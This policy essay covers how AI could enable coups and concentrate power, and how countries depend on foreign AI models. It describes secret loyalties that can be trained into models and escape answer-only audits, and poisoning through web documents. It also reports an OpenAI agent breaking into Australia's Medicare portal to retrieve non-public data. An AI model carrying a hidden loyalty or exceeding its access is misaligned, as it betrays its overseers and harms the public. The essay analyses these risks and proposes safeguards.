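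Fear of a seizure of power lies behind much of the dispute over who should control AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in September that "whoever controls this army of superintelligences would be able to control the country" (Burg and Jekielek, 2026, *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*). He was assuming the systems would obey whoever controlled them. A takeover by AI systems acting for themselves is a separate danger.

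### Why rulers have needed people who can refuse

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to occupy the parliament and officials to carry out his decrees, and either group can refuse. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, and the special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 legislators had voted to end martial law.

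AI might free rulers from this dependence. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay by a political scientist, explains that dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to able ones, because a general who can win a war can also stage a coup. This leaves the state badly run. With AI, a dictator could watch his subordinates more closely or do without them. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

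An official under surveillance can still refuse an order, though at greater risk. Replacing the official with a machine removes the possibility of refusal, unless the machine's designers have built in some equivalent.

### The three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make a coup easier. The simplest is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. An automated army with this loyalty would carry out even its commander's unlawful orders.

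Secret loyalties are harder to see. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has one when somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Some would act only on a preset trigger, while others would decide for themselves when and how to act. Davidson and his co-authors add that a secretly loyal model could pass the loyalty on if it helped build its successors.

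Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train secret loyalties into models with published weights, and that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss them. They also mention a publicly released frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches press reports from July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 looked up what Elon Musk had said. xAI treated the behaviour as a fault and changed the model's instructions. If it was a fault, it was not a secret loyalty, which by definition requires intent, but it shows that a model can favour its owner without anyone planning it.

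The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. A leader with sole access to these could use them to build up enough power to attempt a coup.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead might grow into lasting dominance. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart. If their output doubles at a steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if output doubles in the first year, again in the next six months, then in three months, and so on, the ratio grows. The leader produces 1.4 times as much as its rival after a year, twice as much after 18 months, and nearly five times as much after 22 and a half months, even though the rival is still only six months behind. No one knows whether AI progress will accelerate like this,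 and the lead would stop growing once progress slowed.

### What an executive could do

A chief executive commands no soldiers or police. He could staff his company with AI systems that obeyed only him, but controlling the company would not give him control of a country. The East India Company, the best-known company to have ruled a country, had its own army.

A model secretly loyal to a company executive would be more useful to him than an openly loyal one, because the state would hardly install software that openly answered to someone else. His company trains the models and knows more about them than any customer. But he would have to hide the plan from his engineers, some of whom might refuse or report him, and from a government with strong reason to look for it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* points out that a disloyal model could ignore intelligence that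 incriminated the person it favoured, or refuse to carry out a strike. The think tank wants the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency to test for such behaviour.

An executive also gets the strongest capabilities before anyone else, since his company uses a model internally before selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that this could give companies the kind of cyberweapons and intelligence analysis associated with states, without the democratic checks that apply to states. The voluntary federal review takes place before a broad release, so it would not cover a model that a company kept to itself.

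Cyberweapons do not make anyone obey, however. The police could still arrest an executive who shut down a country's banks. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a cyberattack on automated forces could give the attacker control of them, whereas other kinds of attack would only disable them. An executive's chances therefore depend heavily on how many soldiers and police the government has already replaced with machines.

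*AI Behind Closed Doors* also describes an unintentional seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. Musk had this kind of power over Ukraine's army through Starlink. Such a seizure requires no conspiracy, and it would probably give an executive a veto over some decisions rather than control of the government.

### What a head of state could do

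A president commands the armed forces and can dismiss many officials, but cannot be sure that they will carry out an unlawful order. AI systems loyal only to the president would remove that uncertainty. The president could ask for them openly, because a system that follows every instruction from the chain of command sounds like a well-disciplined army. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, but a soldier may not rely on that presumption if an order is patently illegal. A system trained only to obey would carry out that order too.

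The Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" clause would be little protection, because it leaves the president's lawyers to interpret the law and does not require a model to refuse anything.

A president would need a company's help to plant a secret loyalty in a model, but he would have less to fear from inspectors. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that every institution that can now evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch, which has no incentive to look for loyalty to its own leader. Moving the Commerce Department's testers closer to the White House would worsen this problem.

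Presidents depend on companies for access to the strongest models, but they can try to keep those models from other people, as the administration did in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's best models. There is no evidence that either restriction was part of a plan to hold on to power. A president with such a plan could use similar methods to keep a model from state governments or political opponents.

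History also gives more reason to fear incumbents. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo found in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that classic coups had become rarer since the Cold War, while elected leaders who gradually weakened the checks on themselves had become more common. For now, a head of state is more likely than a company executive to succeed in seizing power, because he already has armed force and needs only obedience, while an executive needs both.

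### If they worked together

An executive and a president acting together would be more dangerous than either alone. The executive could build systems that obeyed them both, and the president could lawfully install those systems in the armed forces and the civil service. Each would also stop checking the other. The company would no longer refuse the government's terms, and the president would not encourage federal testers to examine the company's models. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was healthy in this respect, though both sides behaved badly at times.

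Such partners would have good reason to distrust each other. The president could not rule out that the models were secretly loyal to the executive, and the executive would know that the president could have him arrested. Alliances between politicians and businessmen can collapse quickly. Musk led a cost-cutting drive for Trump in early 2025, and by June they were insulting each other in public. But a partnership might need to last only until the systems were in place.

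### One national project or several companies

Aschenbrenner's government project would bring the president and the developers together by design. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if a single project replaced the competing companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and is very uncertain about the conclusion, but its best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power.

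A single project would make all three risk factors worse. It could more easily keep the best systems to itself, because no Western rival would have anything similar and it would not need to sell them to stay in business. Fewer independent experts would be able to discover a secret loyalty. The project would also work more closely with the government because, according to Forethought, the president can pay close attention to one project but not to many.

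A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. The government might let private companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians and investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. Companies share their models to avoid losing customers, but a project's leaders would share them only because a policy required it, and they might later be powerful enough to ignore that policy.

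Having several companies creates a danger that Forethought's note does not dwell on. With five companies, any of five chief executives might try to plant a secret loyalty, while a single project has one set of leaders. Each of the five would be less likely to succeed than the leaders of a single project, because the other four companies could expose him or help the government resist. That protection requires the government to use more than one supplier. While the Pentagon's classified work depended on Claude alone, a hidden flaw in the model could have affected all of it. Hegseth reduced this particular risk by replacing Anthropic with several companies, though he did it for other reasons.

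The economist Kaushik Basu draws a lesson from nuclear weapons in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* He observes that a country has used atomic bombs in war only once, when the United States had a monopoly on them. Restraint came after the Soviet Union had its own. This is suggestive, but it is a single case. The rivalry that followed also brought the world close to nuclear war in 1962, so even if rivalry prevents a tyranny, it might still cause a disaster.

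For that reason, even opponents of a single project see some advantage in it. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralisation, concedes that companies developing AI separately may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing among Western developers, but thinks that regulation could also do this and that China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own work. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but also a more attractive target.

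The choice depends partly on how likely it is that AI systems will escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others in the field do. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the chance of a takeover by AI systems would be about 50 percent if developers built them as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Someone who agreed with him might accept the greater concentration of power in a single project if it were slower and more careful, but Forethought doubts that it would be.

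An international project could avoid giving one president all the control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AGI might lead to a world government, having a coalition of democracies lead the first AGI project becomes more desirable, under a temporary arrangement with fixed voting shares. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but it also names concentration of power as one of the main reasons to prefer well-regulated private companies.

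The United States has not merged its AI companies. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) notes that Trump's executive order on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the programme leaves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competing.

### The sceptics' case

Nobody has yet staged a coup with AI, so the case for worrying about one rests on argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself lead to catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also calls for careful study of how a disaster would happen. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent years examining predictions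 of environmental collapse, and they find that new risks usually resemble old ones. They accept, however, that governments could use AI to do great harm.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that correction would fail because AI would have replaced the people who might have refused. But governments would first have to hand those people's jobs over to AI, and they do this slowly. The Pentagon took about seven months just to replace one company's models. Local governments in China began to roll back Zero Trust in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* adds that AI systems need engineers, at least for the foreseeable future, so a dictator who got rid of his henchmen would still depend on the people who maintained them.

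A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the Forethought paper, argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because he could not easily use other people to control them. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would go ahead and expose everyone else to both a coup and an AI takeover. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, found that outsiders can plant hidden behaviour in a model by putting documents on the internet for it to learn from, and that developers have great difficulty detecting this. It suggests that the fear of betrayal might deter reckless development.

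Sceptics are right that a coup of this kind is not possible with today's armed forces, which still consist mostly of people, but the case for waiting until somebody tries one is less convincing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the outcomes from which humanity could never recover. Opponents of such a coup would also find it much easier to set conditions before an army automates than afterwards.

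### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make recommendations to both AI developers and governments, because either could defeat a safeguard that applied only to the other. The table lists four safeguards and what each would require of developers and governments.

| Safeguard | What companies would have to do | What the government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of whom a model obeys | Open their weights and training records to independent auditors | Let auditors outside the president's control test its own models |
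| Shared access to strong models | Give up some of their lead over rivals | Give up any claim to keep the best models for itself |
| Several suppliers for critical systems | Make their models work alongside competitors' | Pay for more than one system |
| Rules against unlawful orders | Train models to refuse such orders, including from their own executives | Accept that its systems will sometimes refuse |

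Auditors would have to do more than question a model, because the secret loyalties that Kwon and colleagues describe can evade such questioning. The researchers still call the threat addressable, because a secret loyalty serves a particular person or organisation. Auditors can therefore look for specific signs, such as whether a model treats one politician's crimes differently from another's. Congress could assign audits of the government's own models to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and reports to Congress rather than the president. Its auditors would need security clearances, and the Pentagon would have to let them into classified systems.

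Shared access is harder to reconcile with security. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and perhaps to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation (computing power adjusted for better methods). This would limit how far one company could pull ahead. But each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, and a model that can help a legislature defend its computers can also help someone attack them. A sensible compromise would give other companies, Congress and the courts strong defensive tools without releasing the most dangerous capabilities to everyone.

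The Pentagon should in principle accept a rule that models refuse unlawful orders, since the department demands models only for lawful purposes. But after the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a supplier that trained its models to refuse such orders might be taking a legal risk. Congress could remove that risk by requiring military systems to refuse unlawful orders and stating which orders this covers.

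Congress would also have to decide who settles doubtful cases. A model might misjudge the law in the middle of a battle, but if the president's lawyers could always overrule it, the safeguard would not restrain the president. Congress could limit automatic refusals to clearly illegal orders, such as an order to fire on legislators, and require the model to refer doubtful ones to a human officer, who could still refuse.

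## How the balance differs outside the United States

The US Congress can attach conditions to military AI because the companies that supply it are American. Most parliaments have no leading AI developer in their own country to regulate. Their governments use models trained by foreign companies, and a foreign government may also restrict those models.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that no journal has yet reviewed, cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. According to the index, all 50 of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China, which together hold about 90 percent of the computing power.

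### Dependence on foreign models

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a Commerce Department order of June 2026, allied countries' businesses and government offices that depended on the models lost them without warning. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Customers who bought access through a large cloud company lost it too, because the order bound Anthropic itself. Some businesses had built the models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of a task.

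The department made no exception for allies at first, and the institutions it readmitted early were American. Ordinary American customers waited as long as foreign ones, but they could complain to members of Congress. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

Few countries could build a replacement for American AI. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly 40 billion dollars. Britain has strong researchers and a respected AI Security Institute, but its main public supercomputer for AI, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Google DeepMind began in London but belongs to an American company.

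National data centres do not necessarily end dependence on American technology. According to the index, about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that moves its work from an American cloud service to its own data centre may still depend on American chips, but it gains some protection because Washington would find it harder to switch off installed machines than a cloud service.

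Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that a government take out cheaper insurance by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and enough computers in the country to run it. They estimate that this would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. A cut-off would then leave the government with a weaker model instead of none. The difference still matters for cyber defence. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, the best open-weight model at the time, completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times.

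A backup model makes a cut-off less harmful, but it gives a government no say over what the leading companies build. A few countries have bargaining power through their chip industries. The Dutch company ASML leads in the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacturing of the chips. Other countries would have to negotiate as a group to get published criteria for cut-offs, advance notice and exemptions for allies. Even written promises may not reassure them. The United States could once deny other countries GPS signals in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

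Most countries also play little part in writing international rules. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

A foreign developer can affect a country that has not bought its model, as happened in Australia in 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI says it found no evidence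 that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs. Twenty-nine days later, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for public reports of security flaws. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach when Altman met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, about a week before the email, a meeting reported in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

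Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in late September, and a parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in and opened with an apology. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

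That admission limits how much credit the hearing deserves. Parliament could question Kwon in public, which is more than Americans got from the federal review of Astra. But its members learned what to ask about from the company, and they could not impose a penalty afterwards.

It is doubtful that anyone in Australia could have prosecuted OpenAI over the Medicare attack. The nearest criminal offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, according to Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. A prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge. An AI agent has neither in law, so they would have to be attributed to the company, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody had directed or foreseen. The federal police told an inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported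 a crime, according to HeadTopics. That is a weak reason, because the government was the victim and could have reported one itself.

Australia had other ways to put pressure on OpenAI. It had refused to exempt AI companies from copyright law when they train on Australian work. OpenAI and Anthropic also had partnerships with planned data centres that would be among the country's largest and still needed government clearance, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But a minister who blocked a data centre to punish a break-in would be using an unrelated power to retaliate, as Judge Lin found the American government had done to Anthropic. Australia also wants the investment, and its social media rules had already angered the Trump administration.

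On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company had not taken reasonable steps to stop its model from engaging in harmful conduct. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the conduct.

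A disclosure deadline and a duty to supervise agents would shorten different parts of the delay. Australian law already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and a similar deadline for developers would have cut OpenAI's reporting time from 29 days to three. But OpenAI had already taken 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and only a duty to supervise agents properly would have shortened that period.

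Much of this is still a plan. Albanese said the 18 recommendations he had accepted "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the recommendations' wording is only that the government "consider" it, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. Services Australia, which had overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half, helped carry out the review that produced those recommendations. The government has not published the full review, so Australians cannot judge how well their officials performed either.

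### The European Union's powers over model providers

The European Union already has most of what Australia is planning. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if they are offered in the EU, even by developers based elsewhere. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

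These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It enforces them through its AI Office and now has four main powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers about a model |
| Evaluation | Test a model or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code |
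| Corrective measures | Require the developer to comply or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | Charge up to 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €30 billion in turnover could face a fine of €900 million, which would be a serious loss but might cost less than delaying an important model. Losing the European market would be a much greater threat.

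A recall would affect European customers much as Lutnick's letter did, but a developer would have far more protection. The AI Act states the grounds in advance. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can then go to the EU's Court of Justice. The European Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission. The Commission's power comes closer to the process Anthropic asked for in June than any other power over release described so far.

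There is little record so far of these powers being used. Information requests can remain confidential, so the AI Office may have made some without outsiders knowing. Imposing a fine takes much longer than requesting information. Under a separate law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against Elon Musk's social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that speed, a case opened in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

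The US government also retaliated over the platform case. Later in December 2025, it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country. Commission officials who consider restricting an American model have to expect similar retaliation, and they know that European companies depend on the model. The Commission still has its legal power, but these concerns may make it reluctant to use anything stronger than a request for information.

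The AI Act also leaves a gap for cases like Australia's, because it mainly governs models that a company puts on the European market, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice in 2025 that commits them to sending the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days. But a developer could argue that an unreleased system falls outside the Act, which the code is based on.

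The act gives the Commission no power to make an American company supply Europe or to stop Washington from cutting Europe off. The EU hopes to reduce that risk with a €200 billion investment programme that would help build four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each. For comparison, xAI's Colossus 2 has about 550,000. The European sites would import their chips and pay roughly twice American prices for electricity.

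### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has sought influence by offering AI companies money and energy. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it and Japan together account for more than two-thirds of disclosed national AI investment, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It has also produced its own open-weight models, called Falcon.

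Its largest project is an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirates and the United States announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The plan is for five gigawatts of data centres, a thousand times the power that Isambard-AI draws. OpenAI and several American partners are involved in the first large cluster there.

Under conditions set by Washington, the Emirates accepted US export rules and limits on working with China, and agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. American companies were to operate the campus and sell cloud services from it. G42, the Emirati company building the site, had already sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. After the announcement, G42 still needed the Commerce Department's permission for its chips. In November 2025 the department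 approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced processors, a small part of what a five-gigawatt site would need.

The Emirates have more bargaining power than Australia because American companies want Emirati electricity and capital. But the Emirates have also made themselves easier to pressure, because each new phase of the campus needs more American chips and a later US administration could add conditions. An interruption would do far more damage once AI agents run much of the Emirati government, as its prime minister plans.

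The state's money also reaches the developers directly. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. WIRED published a 2025 memo in which Amodei told his staff that he disliked the idea of enriching dictators but that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment. He wanted the money without giving investors control, and admitted that the prospect of further investment could make their demands harder to resist.

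Emirati investment in Anthropic has not given the investors control of the company, but it may have won them attention from executives who need billions of dollars for computing. There is no public evidence that an Emirati investor has changed a decision about a model's release or use, though such influence would be hard to detect.

### China's hold on its companies

China has leading developers, and its government has far more power over their owners than an American president has over owners in the United States. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled. The listing would have been the world's largest up to that time. Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months. In 2021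 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

Regulators were reasonably concerned that Ant arranged enormous numbers of loans while carrying little of the risk. But they had known that for years, and by acting when they did, they taught other founders to keep their criticism private. Anthropic sued the US government after a similar quarrel, won an injunction within weeks and kept its chief executive. A Chinese founder cannot expect a court to rule against the Communist Party's leadership.

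The Chinese Communist Party exercises most of its control over companies through routine measures. Companies must accommodate party organisations among their staff. State funds have bought stakes of about 1 percent in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can therefore block a chatbot before its release, a power that no American agency has.

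The Chinese authorities also restrict travel by some people in the AI industry. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had to hand in their passports. Engineers who cannot travel freely are less able to move to a foreign rival, so the threat to resign that gave OpenAI's staff leverage in 2023 is weaker in China.

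Moving a company abroad may not free it from its home government's control. Manus, which makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology.

Even so, officials cannot get a good model just by ordering one. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only for running the model. If the report is right, officials could influence which chips the engineers used but could not make those chips work for training, and the Pentagon would have had a similar problem if it had forced Anthropic to train a model.

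China's government also needs successful private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and used its founder's money. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's models had impressed people around the world, President Xi invited the founder to a meeting with other leading businessmen. Jack Ma sat in the front row. China's rulers kept their power over Ma, but they evidently wanted investors and founders to see that he had been forgiven.

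Chinese firms have the most freedom in research and in publishing their models. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. In July 2026 a Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within days. The British and American testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A month earlier, the US government had taken Fable 5 off sale over a single flaw in its safeguards. On that danger, the US government was stricter with Fable 5's developer than the Chinese government was with Moonshot, unless Chinese officials had examined Kimi K3 privately.

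Chinese companies can publish their models only as long as the Communist Party allows it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts have warned Beijing might restrict future models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A foreign government that had saved the weights of Kimi K3 could keep using it but would have no right to its successor.
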